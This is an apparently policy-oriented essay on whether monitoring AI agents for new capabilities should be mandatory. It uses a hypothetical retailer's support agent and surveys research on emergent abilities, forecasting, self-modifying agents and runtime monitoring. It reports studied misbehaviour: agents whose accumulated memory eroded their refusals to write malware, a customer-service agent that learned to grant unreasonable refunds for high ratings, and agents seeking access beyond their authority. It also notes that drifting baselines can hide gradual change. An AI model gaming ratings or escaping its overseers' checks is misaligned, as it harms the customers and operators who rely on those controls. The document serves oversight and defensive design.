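# Should monitoring for new capabilities be a mandatory control for AI agents?

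## What capability monitoring is and what "mandatory" can mean

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model plans and takes actions through tools, with limited human direction. Organisations commonly assess an agent and approve it for a particular job before putting it to work. Its abilities may change afterwards, or may already have been greater than anyone thought. Capability monitoring means checking repeatedly, by observation or by test, for abilities that an agent lacked at its last assessment or that nobody knew it had. The question is whether organisations should be required to do this for security, or should decide for themselves.

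An imaginary retailer puts an agent on its customer-support desk. In January the security team approves it to read tickets and draft replies for staff to check and send. In April the developer of the underlying model replaces it with a stronger one. In June the retailer's engineers let the agent run code, so that it can help staff with spreadsheets attached to complaints. That month they also give it a memory that persists from one customer to the next. The January approval is still in force, but it covers only reading tickets and drafting replies.

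### How an approved agent comes to do more

Suppose the retailer's new model can keep track of long tasks, while the old one lost track after a few steps. The agent can now work through a year of tickets and assemble a profile of a single customer, though nobody at the retailer has changed its instructions or permissions. If the retailer runs thirty agents on that model, all thirty change on the same day. *AI Agents in Action* (2026), the World Economic Forum's playbook for companies that adopt agents, warns that flaws in a shared model can spread this way, and there is no reason why new abilities should spread any differently.

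The code tool lets the agent do much more than analyse spreadsheets. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025), a governance framework from Singapore, defines capabilities as the actions a system can carry out autonomously with the tools and resources it can reach. It notes that a list of tools is a poor guide to those actions. A single connection to GitHub, a site where programmers keep code, lets an agent read colleagues' proposed changes and also commit its own code. Adding a third-party component can also widen access. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, lists emergent capabilities among the risks of agents and describes a scenario close to the retailer's. An organisation adds a third-party scheduling component to its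 support agent without thoroughly reviewing the component's privileges. An attacker takes over the component, the agent keeps relying on permission checks from start-up, and the attacker moves across to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

Memory adds capabilities more slowly. Over the summer, the support agent stores notes on which phrasings staff approve without edits, and keeps a short script it wrote in July to read invoices. By September, it can do in one step what it could not do reliably in June. No engineer has released anything, so the retailer's record of changes has no entries for those months.

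An agent can also gain abilities from other agents. Say the support agent can pass a ticket to a billing agent that reads accounts and issues refunds. The World Economic Forum proposes a rule of intersection, under which an agent called by another may do only what both have permission to do. These two agents have no permissions in common, so under the rule a ticket from the support agent should never produce a refund. But their combined capability includes everything either can do alone, plus whatever they can achieve by combining steps, so a persuasive ticket may well lead to a refund unless software enforces the rule. The Forum adds that a system can breach policy even if every part is perfectly certified.

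A capability can also be newly discovered in an agent that has not changed. Emergent capability, as the term is used here, covers any capability that was not designed in or not known at the last assessment, so it includes old abilities discovered late. (Whether abilities also appear suddenly as models grow is disputed.) The Centre for Future Generations' *Unexpected capabilities* explains that late discoveries are to be expected because a test can prove that an ability is present but not that it is absent. A model that lies in none of a hundred tests may still lie in other situations. Even on the generous assumption that the tests were a random sample of real use, that result would be compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with lying in almost 3 per cent of cases, because 0.97 to the power of 100 is about 0.05. At that rate, a support desk handling ten thousand tickets a month would see about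 three hundred lies.

Because of these differences, any monitoring duty needs scheduled checks as well as reassessment triggers. A reassessment trigger is an event, such as a model upgrade or a new tool, that obliges an organisation to assess an agent again. Triggers suit the April upgrade and the code tool, since each has a date. Triggers alone will miss memory that grows by a few notes a day, which has no such date, and an ability that was there from the start, which produces no event until somebody discovers it.

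### Capability, authority and behaviour

According to the World Economic Forum, organisations can increasingly describe what an agent is capable of but often lack a consistent way to decide what it may do in a given workflow. The Forum defines authority as the permissions granted to act, such as permission to read, write, execute, communicate or transact. Behaviour, as distinct from capability and authority, is what the agent has actually done.

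Let C be everything the agent can do if it tries, given its model, tools, memory and access. Let A be everything it is permitted to do, and B everything it has done so far. An agent must be able to do something at the time it does it, so new behaviour always falls within current capability. What the agent is permitted to do has no such link to what it can do or has done. Actions in B but outside A are breaches, and actions in C but outside A are exposure, meaning the agent could take them although nobody has allowed them.

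Behaviour monitoring means watching what an agent does in order to spot errors, misuse or breaches, so it works on B. In July the retailer's logs might show only a month of polite drafts, even if the agent could run code to copy the customer database to an outside address. A log reveals a new capability only after the agent has used it.

Equally, testing what an agent can do does not show what it has done. The retailer might commission capability elicitation, which is testing that tries to draw out the most a system can do, and learn that the agent can copy the database. It would still not know whether the agent did so last Tuesday. Many harms also require no new capability. An agent that promises a customer money the shop does not owe is using the drafting skill that the security team approved in January. A review of permissions would have turned up nothing in April, because the model had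 changed without any change to the permissions file.

Some limits on authority also limit capability. An instruction that forbids the agent to issue refunds limits only its authority. If the retailer also withholds the credentials for the payment system, it limits the agent's capability as well. The Australian Signals Directorate illustrates the difference with an agent whose job is to install software patches and which has write access across the file system. An insider asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs, which it can do because its access isn't limited to what patching requires.

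The usual vocabulary of monitoring does not mark these distinctions well. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards institute NIST, sorts the monitoring of AI systems in use into six categories: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. Capabilities fall under functionality, which mainly concerns whether the system continues to work as intended. A support agent that drafts as well as before would pass that test even if it could now also write malicious software. The category is defined loosely enough to include a search for new abilities, but a company could run a respectable programme covering all six categories without one. A law that required only "monitoring" would therefore allow companies to skip that search.

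### Preventive and detective controls

In security, a control is a measure that prevents, detects or corrects a failure, and that someone can check is in place. Preventive controls make a failure harder to cause. The main one for agents is least privilege, giving an agent only the access its task needs. The Australian Signals Directorate adds an approved list of tools and a ban on agents changing their own privileges. Detective controls show when something has gone wrong or is about to. The agencies' examples include logs of tool use, and software that compares an agent's activity with a baseline and raises an alert or pauses the agent when the activity is unusual.

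Capability monitoring is a slightly unusual detective control because it looks for a condition that precedes any failure. It stops nothing by itself. If a July test shows that the support agent can export customer data, the retailer is no safer until someone narrows the code tool's access, goes back to the old model, or approves the agent again knowing it has this capability.

Good preventive controls may reduce the need to monitor for new capabilities. If the code tool runs in a sealed environment with no network connection, a more capable model may add little risk. For many agents, a careful capability inventory (a record of every tool, data source, permission and sub-agent that the agent can reach) may improve safety more than a battery of tests. But a barrier that held against the old model may not hold against its successor, which is presumably why the agencies also recommend regular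 assessments of whether an agent can get round its safeguards. An agent's privileges can also change over time. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, reviews those permissions only when it first deploys the agent, and discovers how broad they were only when an attacker gains them.

The other half of the definition, that somebody can check the control is there, is harder to meet. An auditor can see whether a firewall is switched on, but it is much less clear what evidence would show that a retailer has looked hard enough for unknown abilities. One participant in the workshops behind the report by Rao and colleagues complained of "a lack of standards to monitor post-deployment monitoring against", and others were unsure what to monitor.

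### What can make a control mandatory

A control is mandatory when an organisation is not allowed to omit it. Such requirements can come from several sources, and they differ in how widely they apply and how serious the consequences of breaching them are.

| Source of the duty | Who imposes it | Whom it reaches | What follows if the retailer skips the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Legislature or regulator | Everyone in scope, willing or not | A fine, an order or liability |
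| Certification | Standards body, through an auditor | Organisations that want the certificate | Loss of the certificate, and of customers who insist on it |
| Contract | Customer, supplier or insurer | The parties | Damages, termination or an unpaid claim |
| Internal policy | The organisation's own management | Its staff | A blocked release, unless management waives the rule |

Internal policy is in one sense the weakest of these, because whoever wrote the rule can repeal it. Day to day, though, it may constrain a project more than a statute does. Under the World Economic Forum's scheme, leadership endorses a standing policy on agents, each deployment has a named owner who approves material changes in capability, access or context, and a project that fails the criteria at one stage goes back before it can enter the next. The US government also has internal rules of this kind. Rao and colleagues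 point to a memorandum from the White House budget office that sets continuous-monitoring requirements for federal agencies.

The strength of the verb is separate from the source of the requirement. "Must" means that omitting the measure is a breach. "Should" lets an organisation omit it for a good reason, which it may or may not have to write down. "May" only permits the measure, which is useful where it would otherwise be unclear whether monitoring is allowed, for instance because the logs hold customers' private messages. Khoo and colleagues use a similar scale, in which organisations must adopt the most basic controls, should adopt or adapt the standard ones, and are recommended to add the rest for high-risk systems. Their "must" applies only once an organisation takes up the framework. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners call monitoring, governance and human oversight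 "not optional safeguards but essential prerequisites", but their document is general advice and carries no penalty.

Even a legal requirement can depend on someone's judgment. If the retailer must reassess its agent after any material change, someone has to decide whether three months of accumulated notes are material, and the retailer has a stake in the decision.

### Developers and deployers

A monitoring duty must also specify who has to carry it out. The developer is the organisation that trains the model. The deployer (some sources say operator) is the organisation that runs an agent for its own purposes, here the retailer. The developer knows in advance when a new model is coming and can test it at length, but can't see the retailer's code tool or what the agent has stored in memory. The retailer can see both, but probably employs nobody who could run a serious elicitation test. A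 duty on the developer alone would therefore miss most of what happened in June, while a duty on the retailer alone would require the retailer to find out what its supplier's model can do.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners divide their advice accordingly, addressing design mainly to developers and day-to-day operation to vendors and operators. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes responsibility for agent risk as spread across developers, deployers, cloud platforms and open-source projects, and concludes that no single actor can make agents secure. OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* warns that when several parties could each have prevented a harm, each can blame the others. It therefore recommends that at least one human entity be accountable for every uncompensated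 direct harm that an agent causes. Assigning that accountability does not by itself determine who must monitor the agent for new capabilities.

### Three positions

The strictest rule would require capability monitoring for every agent. Its defenders can cite the retailer's support agent, which was about as harmless as agents get in January. An exemption for harmless agents would have covered it then, and might have still covered it after it was upgraded and given a code tool and memory. The drawback is that even an agent that only books meeting rooms would need some monitoring, though the rules could allow a lighter version.

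A narrower option is to require monitoring only above a risk threshold. Its effect then depends heavily on where the threshold is set and who sets it. Khoo and colleagues let each organisation set its own, and give two hypothetical examples. For an agent that researches topics on the web, a cut-off of 3 out of 5 for impact and 4 out of 5 for likelihood reduces 38 applicable risks to 10 that need controls. For an agent that writes and deploys web apps, a more cautious company sets both cut-offs at 3, and 25 of 48 risks remain. Thresholds can also be circular, since an agent may cross one by gaining a capability that only monitoring would have revealed. Lawmakers could avoid some of this circularity by tying the threshold to access, so that any agent able to run code or move money is covered whatever its tests show, because an inventory is enough to establish which agents have that access.

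The last position lets each organisation decide whether to monitor, using guidance to inform the decision and the threat of liability to discourage carelessness. Its supporters can still think monitoring is important. An expert who spoke to Scientific American was wary of rushing to legislate after every new incident. The expert thought better monitoring and clearer civil liability might deal with immediate failures in testing, but saw responsibility for agents in general use as the larger question. Under this arrangement, the retailer would decide whether a code tool calls for a new assessment, and might have to defend that decision in court if customers' data leaked.

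## Experiments on whether capabilities appear without warning

Monitoring the retailer's support agent between upgrades is worth the money only if forecasts of new capabilities fail or the agent changes in the meantime. Otherwise, the retailer could look up what its next model will be able to do, check the agent once before the April upgrade, and leave it alone until the next one. Researchers have studied forecasting since 2022, mostly by comparing language models of different sizes. Research on agents that change after training is scarcer and more recent.

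### Jumps that come with size

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, defined an emergent ability as one that larger models have and smaller ones lack, so that extending the trend from the smaller models would not have predicted it. Arithmetic is one of their clearest examples. OpenAI's GPT-3 models with fewer than 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) scored close to zero at adding and subtracting three-digit numbers, but the 13-billion-parameter version did far better than chance. Google's LaMDA models made the same jump only at 68 billion parameters.

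Experts could also misjudge what was limiting a model. GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even at 175 billion parameters. Its developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be the reason. Google's PaLM later did better than chance at 540 billion parameters without the redesign they had proposed.

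Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a test that accepts only an exact answer needs every token to be right. Suppose the model's prediction error falls steadily as its number of parameters N grows. The probability p of getting a single token right is then

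p = exp(−(N/c)^α), with c positive and α negative,

and it climbs smoothly towards 1. If an answer has L tokens and errors are independent of one another, the chance of a perfect answer is about p^L. For an answer of ten tokens, the arithmetic looks like this:

| Chance that one token is right | Expected wrong tokens out of ten | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.6 | 4 | 0.6% |
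| 0.7 | 3 | 2.8% |
| 0.8 | 2 | 10.7% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 34.9% |

The middle column falls by one at each step, while the last column hardly changes at first and then rises sharply. Small tests exaggerate the effect. At p = 0.5 the model gets about one answer in a thousand right, so it will score zero on a test of a hundred questions about nine times in ten.

Schaeffer and colleagues used answers from the GPT-3 family to test whether sudden jumps in ability depend on how answers are scored. Performance on four-digit addition rose sharply with model size when only exact matches counted, but the same answers improved gradually when scored by how many tokens would have to change to make them correct. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. More than 92 per cent of the emergent abilities that other researchers had claimed on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared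 under two all-or-nothing scoring rules. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors are not really independent and that language models may still have emergent abilities.

### When only the finished task counts

All-or-nothing scoring is often appropriate for a deployer. Suppose that copying the retailer's customer database to an outside address takes ten consecutive steps, so an agent that completes only nine leaks nothing. If each step succeeds half the time, about one in a thousand attempts succeeds, and the retailer would probably never see it happen. If a new model gets each step right nine times in ten, about a third of attempts succeed. An attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts rises from 1 per cent to nearly 99 per cent.

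The formula fits real agents only loosely, since they can notice a failed step and try again, or make an early mistake that ruins every later step. Still, the calculation suggests an easy way to improve testing. A retailer has some chance of noticing that its agent is getting closer to being able to steal if it records how many of the ten steps the agent can complete, but very little if it records only completed thefts. Even step-by-step scores give warning only if someone measures them at intermediate values of p. The developer can do this by testing copies of the model saved during training, but the retailer sees only the old and new releases, and p may go from 0.5 to 0.9 between them.

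### Where the dispute stands

Smooth measures can also be misleading. A model that answers 9,247 to a sum whose answer is 1,247 has only one digit wrong, but it is off by 8,000. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) makes a similar criticism of the Brier score, a continuous measure for multiple-choice questions on which lower is better. It compares two models that ignore the question and score 1.5 and 0.75. On a test with four options and evenly distributed right answers, a model scores 1.5 if it always assigns all the probability to option A, and 0.75 if it assigns equal probability to every option. The score can therefore halve without the model learning anything about the questions. The paper reports that some abilities still have a tipping point under continuous measures, once the model's training loss (its error at predicting text) falls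 low enough.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models hundreds of times to add long numbers, changing only the random seed, which sets a model's starting values and the order of its training data. At many model sizes, the runs split into a group that could add numbers longer than any in the training data and a group that could not. The share of successful runs mostly rose gradually with size, but a researcher who trains one model at each size, as is usual, sees a jump wherever one model fails and the next larger one succeeds.

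The split remained with a continuous score. It also appeared in Qwen2.5, a family of ordinary language models, when Zhao and colleagues wiped part of the network and retrained it with 80 random seeds. When multiple-choice questions made up 10 per cent of the training mix, some of the half-billion-parameter models scored near zero because they could not follow the answer format. Others scored 25 per cent, the score for guessing, or better. All the models three times as large reached about 25 per cent.

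Models also acquire skills at different points in training. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined ten training runs at each of five sizes of Pythia, a family of open models with saved copies from throughout training. On one task, continuing a repeated sequence of numbers, some of the smaller models never succeeded, while all ten runs at each of the two largest sizes did, usually sooner than the smaller models that learned it. Within a run, the probability of the right answer stayed tiny, then jumped between one saved copy and the next. The jump coincided with a change in attention, the mechanism by which a model picks out which earlier words to use. Transplanting the new attention patterns into the previous copy immediately gave it most of the ability.

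The 2023 argument therefore holds in part. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) summarizes the literature as showing that carefully chosen measures remove some of the irregularity but cannot eliminate it. Both camps accept that all-or-nothing scores jump, but they still disagree about how often some smoother quantity would have given warning.

An ability that improved smoothly over five versions of a model can also surprise a company that never tested for it. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) separates claims about sharp improvement from claims about abilities that nobody trained the model to have. The second kind is closer to the retailer's problem.

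### Forecasting the next ability

Even if most jumps came from scoring, choosing better scores may not make forecasting easy. Schaeffer did not find it easy a year after the mirage paper, when he co-wrote *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). That paper notes that training loss follows well-established laws but that the evidence on specific abilities is less conclusive.

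In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tests from an earlier study and found that performance followed a simple, predictable curve in only 18 of them, or 39 per cent. In the others, performance got worse with scale, rose and fell, showed no trend, was too noisy to use, or improved suddenly. The trend could also depend on the experimental set-up. Of ten tests that two research groups had both used, three showed different trends in the two groups' results. Lourie, Hu and Cho add that better techniques may eventually make forecasting performance routine.

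*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that learns to predict a model's future scores from its past ones, without assuming they follow a particular curve. Across 66 tests, its predictions of accuracy were off by 1.99 per cent on average, compared with 3.56 per cent for the older method. This is a clear improvement, but the average error can be low even if the method misses the one ability that jumps. The method also requires an existing test for the ability being predicted.

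In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) tried to predict when each of 30 small models, trained with identical settings, would learn to continue repeated patterns. He watched for an internal structure that normally forms first. Its timing predicted the timing of the ability almost perfectly (a rank correlation of 0.977), with a median warning of 975 training steps, or about 15 per cent of the run. He then tested the method on a made-up language in which the structure was useful by itself. There, the structure alone gave a false alarm in all ten runs where he had blocked the ability, while a stricter rule that combined several signs gave no false alarms. Howe limits his claim to small models and to named abilities whose precursors are already known, so it does not cover abilities that nobody has thought of.

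A developer can use methods like these because it has the saved copies and can look inside them, but the retailer must rely on public information. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) used only public information to forecast how agents would perform. It first used a straight line to predict a model's rating in Chatbot Arena, where people vote between pairs of answers, from its release date. It then used an S-shaped curve to predict the model's score on a test of agents from that rating. For Cybench, a set of security challenges, it forecast that the best agents would score 66 per cent in January 2026 and reach 90 per cent around December 2026, with a 95 per cent interval for the latter date of April 2026 to April 2029.

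Progress was faster than forecast. In Anthropic's runs of 35 Cybench challenges, Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, succeeded in 89 per cent of attempts. Its successor, Opus 4.6, succeeded in all of them in February 2026, before even the earliest date in the forecast interval. The comparison is rough, since Anthropic used only part of the test and its own set-up. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecast might be too cautious because it did not account for models spending more computing time on each problem. Even so, a company that scheduled its next capability review by the forecast would have held it too late.

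### What one upgrade can bring

From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the failure rate on those challenges fell from 11 per cent to zero. Assuming again that steps are independent, the chance of completing a job made up of five tasks of similar difficulty would rise from about 56 per cent to near certainty. Claude Mythos Preview, a later and stronger model, also scored 100 per cent. A deployer comparing it with Opus 4.6 on this test would have seen no change, because the test had no questions hard enough to distinguish the two models.

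Customers may get such gains without asking for them. SecurityWeek reported in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 finds software vulnerabilities at close to the rate of Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's strongest models, though it is much weaker at turning them into working attacks. Anthropic says it avoided training Opus 5 directly on offensive security tasks and that the gains are a by-product of general improvement. The retailer might therefore upgrade to get better replies to shoppers and also acquire an agent that can find vulnerabilities in its software.

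Upgrades can loosen restrictions too. Anthropic expected the filters on Opus 5 to intervene about 85 per cent less often than those on Fable 5, another of its models. The Opus 5 filters still block requests to write attack code, and in Anthropic's own products they pass those requests to an older model. So a deployer that tests the new release measures the model and the developer's filters together, and either can change.

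### Better tools around the same model

A scaffold is the program around a model that gives it tools, selects its input and sets how many attempts it gets. Pimpale and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, a deliberately plain scaffold with two ways to run code, a file editor and a limit of 50 messages. The model solved about 33 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test that uses real programming faults. With the best public scaffold, the same model solved 62.2 per cent. Leading scaffolds may use more computing time, make several attempts at a problem and include instructions written for the test.

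They forecast that agents would reach 90 per cent around March 2026 with the best scaffolds, but not until January 2028 with the plain one. On that estimate, good engineering around a model could help as much as almost two years of progress in the models themselves, at least for this kind of work. A scaffold tuned to one test may help much less on others. On Cybench, where people had put less effort into tuning, the gap was only six months.

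The result is a problem for any rule that requires reassessment only when the model changes. The retailer's engineers could let the support agent retry failed code or check its own work, and consider this a reliability fix. The developer's tests would not cover the new setup, and the retailer's list of permissions would stay the same.

### Agents that alter themselves

The retailer's agent also changed over the summer without anyone modifying it, by saving notes and a script. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) studied what can go wrong with such agents, testing ones that retrain their own model, accumulate memory, write or adopt tools, or rearrange their own workflow.

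In one memory experiment, Shao and colleagues had a coding agent work through programming problems for three rounds and write itself a summary of useful strategies. They then asked it to write harmful software, with and without those notes. It refused 99.4 per cent of the requests without the notes and 54.4 per cent with them. The share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent. Because the comparison was with an agent that had no notes, it's hard to tell whether the lessons themselves caused the change or whether any long block of coding advice would have had a similar effect. Telling the agent to treat the notes as reference material brought refusals back only to 66.9 per cent.

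In another experiment, closer to the retailer's support desk, a customer-service agent dealt with 100 rounds of simulated users, and researchers gave it ten test queries every ten rounds. It behaved steadily until round 60 and then suddenly got much worse. Its logs record that shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds earn high ratings. With only ten queries at each check, the exact shape of the decline is uncertain, but a quarterly review could easily have missed it. When agents retrained their own models, by contrast, safety declined gradually over 200 training steps.

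Shao and colleagues tested how safely agents make and use tools by giving them pairs of tasks. An agent might write a tool to unpack archives, then receive a malicious archive built to overwrite files elsewhere on the computer. Across eight models and 25 such pairs, agents acted unsafely in 65.5 per cent of cases on average, either because the tool was flawed or because they used a sound tool carelessly. Agents were even worse at vetting other people's code. When the researchers hid malicious code in copies of popular GitHub projects, the best model refused to turn them into tools only 7.28 per cent of the time. That rose to 69.0 per cent when the model was prompted to check the code for safety beforehand.

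The workflow experiment began with an agent that answered programming questions. Over 20 rounds, software searched for a better workflow and settled on one that wrote three answers and combined them. The share of harmful requests it refused fell from 36.3 to 5.6 per cent. The step that combined the answers tended to favour the most detailed one, which was often the most dangerous when the request was for malware.

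Much of this is a change in willingness rather than capability. The coding agent could presumably write harmful software before it had any notes, so a test of its maximum capability might have given the same result in both conditions. Newly written or adopted tools do change capability, since they let an agent do new things or do existing tasks more reliably. A requirement to monitor only for new capabilities would therefore catch the tools but could miss the change in refusals, which may matter more to the retailer.

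### From the laboratory to the support desk

Many of the experiments on emergence used very small models, because training hundreds of large ones would cost too much. The largest Pythia model in the study by Baherwani and colleagues has 410 million parameters, and GPT-3, released in 2020, is more than 400 times larger. Chance differences between training runs may matter less in commercial models, since larger models acquired each skill more reliably, or they may affect harder skills in the same way. Developers seldom train the same large model twice, so it is hard to tell which is true.

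The agent experiments have a different weakness, because Shao and colleagues built their cases to expose particular failures, with invented histories in some and simulated customers in others. A rate of 65.5 per cent on 25 traps is good evidence that the failure exists, but it does not show how often a real support desk would encounter it. The results also do not show how much harm would have got past ordinary safeguards, such as a sealed environment.

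Laboratory tests can also miss abilities, because researchers test for the ones they have thought of, while users try many other things. The Centre for Future Generations quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that a developer has to deploy a model to a million people before discovering some of the things it can do. The Centre gives the example of ChatGPT, which responded to requests to repeat certain odd terms with an unrelated number or the definition of another word. The behaviour was harmless, and OpenAI's engineers had no particular reason to test for it.

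None of these experiments measured how often an ordinary upgrade, new tool or month of accumulated memory gives a deployed agent an ability that matters, which is what a regulator would most like to know. The retailer could begin to measure this for its own agent by running last month's tickets through the old and new versions in a sealed copy of its systems and examining every action that differs. It would learn something about its own support desk that it couldn't learn from a benchmark, but only for the kinds of request customers made that month.

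## Watching a running agent for changes in what it can do

Replaying old tickets before an upgrade does not catch changes that happen between upgrades. The retailer cannot look inside the model, but it can see how the support agent is set up and what the agent does. It can compare the current set-up with the one it approved, record the agent's actions and look for unfamiliar ones, and decide beforehand how to respond to each kind of finding.

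### Comparing the agent with the approved version

A capability inventory helps with monitoring only if someone saved a copy when the agent was approved. Software can then build a new inventory from the agent's current configuration and list the differences.

Programmers already keep lists of this kind, called software bills of materials, which name the components inside a program. *AgentRiskBOM* (2026) proposes a version for agents and scores the ordinary version zero for its coverage of tool permissions, communication between agents and external actions. The proposed version records tools, autonomy, memory, approvals, logging and model details in fields with a fixed format, so a program can pick out risky changes between two versions without anyone rereading the documentation.

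For the support agent, the comparison might look like this:

| Part of the agent | Approved in January | Found in September |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Original version | Successor, installed in April |
| Tools | Read tickets, draft replies | The same, plus run code |
| Systems reached through tools | Ticket database | Ticket database, shared files, any address the code tool can contact |
| Memory | Nothing kept between customers | Notes on approved phrasings, a script for reading invoices |
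| Other agents | None | Billing agent, which reads accounts and issues refunds |

The third row takes the most work. The configuration file lists the code tool, but it may not show that the tool runs on a machine with a saved password for the shared drive. The retailer has to list the systems and credentials each tool can reach, then what those systems can reach, and so on until it finds nothing new. It has to do the same for sub-agents. If the billing agent can email suppliers, the support agent may be able to email them through the billing agent, although the support agent's own configuration doesn't list email.

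A tool on someone else's server can also change without the retailer changing anything. Many agents reach tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside software. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that these servers can insert new instructions while an agent is running. *AgentRiskBOM* includes a hash of each tool's description, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the text does. The hash would reveal a rewritten description, but it would not reveal a change to the tool's code if the description stayed the same.

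The survey proposes its own bill of materials, which includes the model's version and a fingerprint of its weights or a certificate for them. If the model runs on the developer's servers, only the developer can supply these. The survey also notes that version numbers cannot fully describe how a model behaves. The September comparison will therefore show that the model changed in April, which is enough to trigger a reassessment, but not what the new model can do.

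A score based on these differences can help operators decide how closely to watch the agent. *MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025), a monitoring framework by members of Barclays bank's model risk team, rates agents from 0 to 3 on twelve features. Four concern autonomy, four adaptability and four continuity, which is how much the agent carries over from one session to the next. The total is divided by 36 to give an index, which places the agent in one of four tiers, and agents in higher tiers are monitored more often. Scored roughly, the January support agent might get 5 points, or 0.14, which is in the lowest tier. Longer plans, the code tool and persistent memory might bring it to 14 points, or 0.39, and move it up a tier. Another assessor's scores could easily differ by a few points.

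### Recording what the agent does

The inventory shows that the agent has a memory, but not how the notes in it have changed the agent's work. To see that, the retailer needs telemetry, the records a system sends out as it runs. *AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026), a paper on a logging framework from Berkeley, argues that auditing an agent before release is not enough because its behaviour varies from run to run.

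MI9 groups its records into three classes: plans, goals and memory use; actions such as tool calls and permission requests; and messages to other agents or to people. The July record for a single ticket might show that the agent planned to add up a customer's invoices, opened the attachment, called the code tool, asked for access to the shared drive, was refused, and drafted a reply. The refusal is worth keeping because a log of only successful actions would omit the agent's attempt to go beyond its authority.

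The product a deployer buys determines how much of this it can collect. Wang and colleagues note that some agent software exposes planning steps, while software that only wraps a developer's interface mostly exposes actions. *TraceAegis* (2025) is designed for deployers who can see very little. It uses only the order of tool calls and their inputs and outputs, which a deployer can record at the gateway the agent's requests pass through. The model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a task, is valuable where available. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitoring with it outperformed monitoring actions alone.

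The retailer should not rely entirely on the agent's own records. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion piece by a security vendor's co-founder, recommends learning an agent's normal behaviour from the logs of the systems it acts on, and keeping those logs out of the agent's reach. The ticket database would then have its own record of every read, regardless of what the agent reported.

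The simplest detector checks each action against a list of what the agent has done so far. The retailer sorts actions into types, such as reading a ticket, running code or sending data to an outside address, and raises an alert when a type appears for the first time. It can do the same for sequences, because the agent may routinely read customer records and send messages without ever having done one directly after the other. With ten types of action there are 100 possible pairs and 1,000 possible sequences of three, so tracking longer sequences produces many more alerts about harmless behavior.

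A drift detector looks instead for a change in proportions. MI9 keeps a separate baseline for each goal, so that it does not compare an agent handling complaints with the same agent answering delivery questions. One of its measures is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If p is an action's share of the baseline, q its share now, and m the average of the two, then

JS = ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m),

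with the sums running over all types of action. The score is 0 when the two patterns are identical and 1 when they have no actions in common.

Suppose reading and drafting each made up half of the support agent's actions in spring. In July, running code accounts for 2 per cent and the others for 49 per cent each, which gives a drift score of 0.010. In another week the agent runs no code, but long customer complaints raise reading to 62 per cent and lower drafting to 38. That week scores 0.011, slightly higher than the week with a new tool. A single data export among ten thousand actions would score about 0.00005. Drift scores are better suited to detecting lasting changes in behaviour, and the retailer would need the list of firsts to notice a single export.

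MI9 also checks sequences against rules. In one example, the software reports a violation if a manager has not approved a bank transfer within 60 seconds after it is made. The retailer could similarly require staff to approve any message the agent sends to an outside address after reading the customer database. Such a rule works well, but only for sequences that somebody has thought of in advance.

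Every baseline also goes out of date. After the April upgrade, the new model may do the same job with a different mix of actions, and comparing it with the old pattern could produce alerts all week. If the retailer learns a fresh baseline from the new model's first month, whatever the model did that month becomes normal. A baseline that updates every day would also come to treat gradual changes caused by the agent's memory as normal. The retailer can reduce this problem by keeping a frozen copy of the pattern from its last assessment and comparing the agent with both that copy and the current baseline.

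### From an alert to a decision

The retailer needs to decide in advance who will act on an alert and what they are allowed to do. TechRadar's piece recommends recording each agent's owner, access and model in the inventory.

A difference in the inventory can trigger an automatic response. If the code tool is not on the approved list, the gateway can refuse to run it until the owner signs off. The comparison then works as a preventive control as well as a detective one.

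Unfamiliar behaviour calls for more judgment, and MI9 has four levels of containment for it. Suppose the support agent runs code and then contacts an outside address for the first time. At the mildest level, the agent keeps working, but the software records more detail and a person approves risky steps. At the second, it may finish the current ticket but not start new plans. The third removes the code tool or replaces it with a safer version. The fourth moves the agent into an isolated environment with simulated tool responses, where staff can watch what it tries to do and its actions have no real effect.

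Wang and colleagues prefer these steps to an abrupt shutdown, which could leave a trading agent's positions unhedged halfway through a transaction. Suspending a support agent does less harm because staff can write their own replies for a day, so the retailer can suspend its agent on weaker evidence than a bank could.

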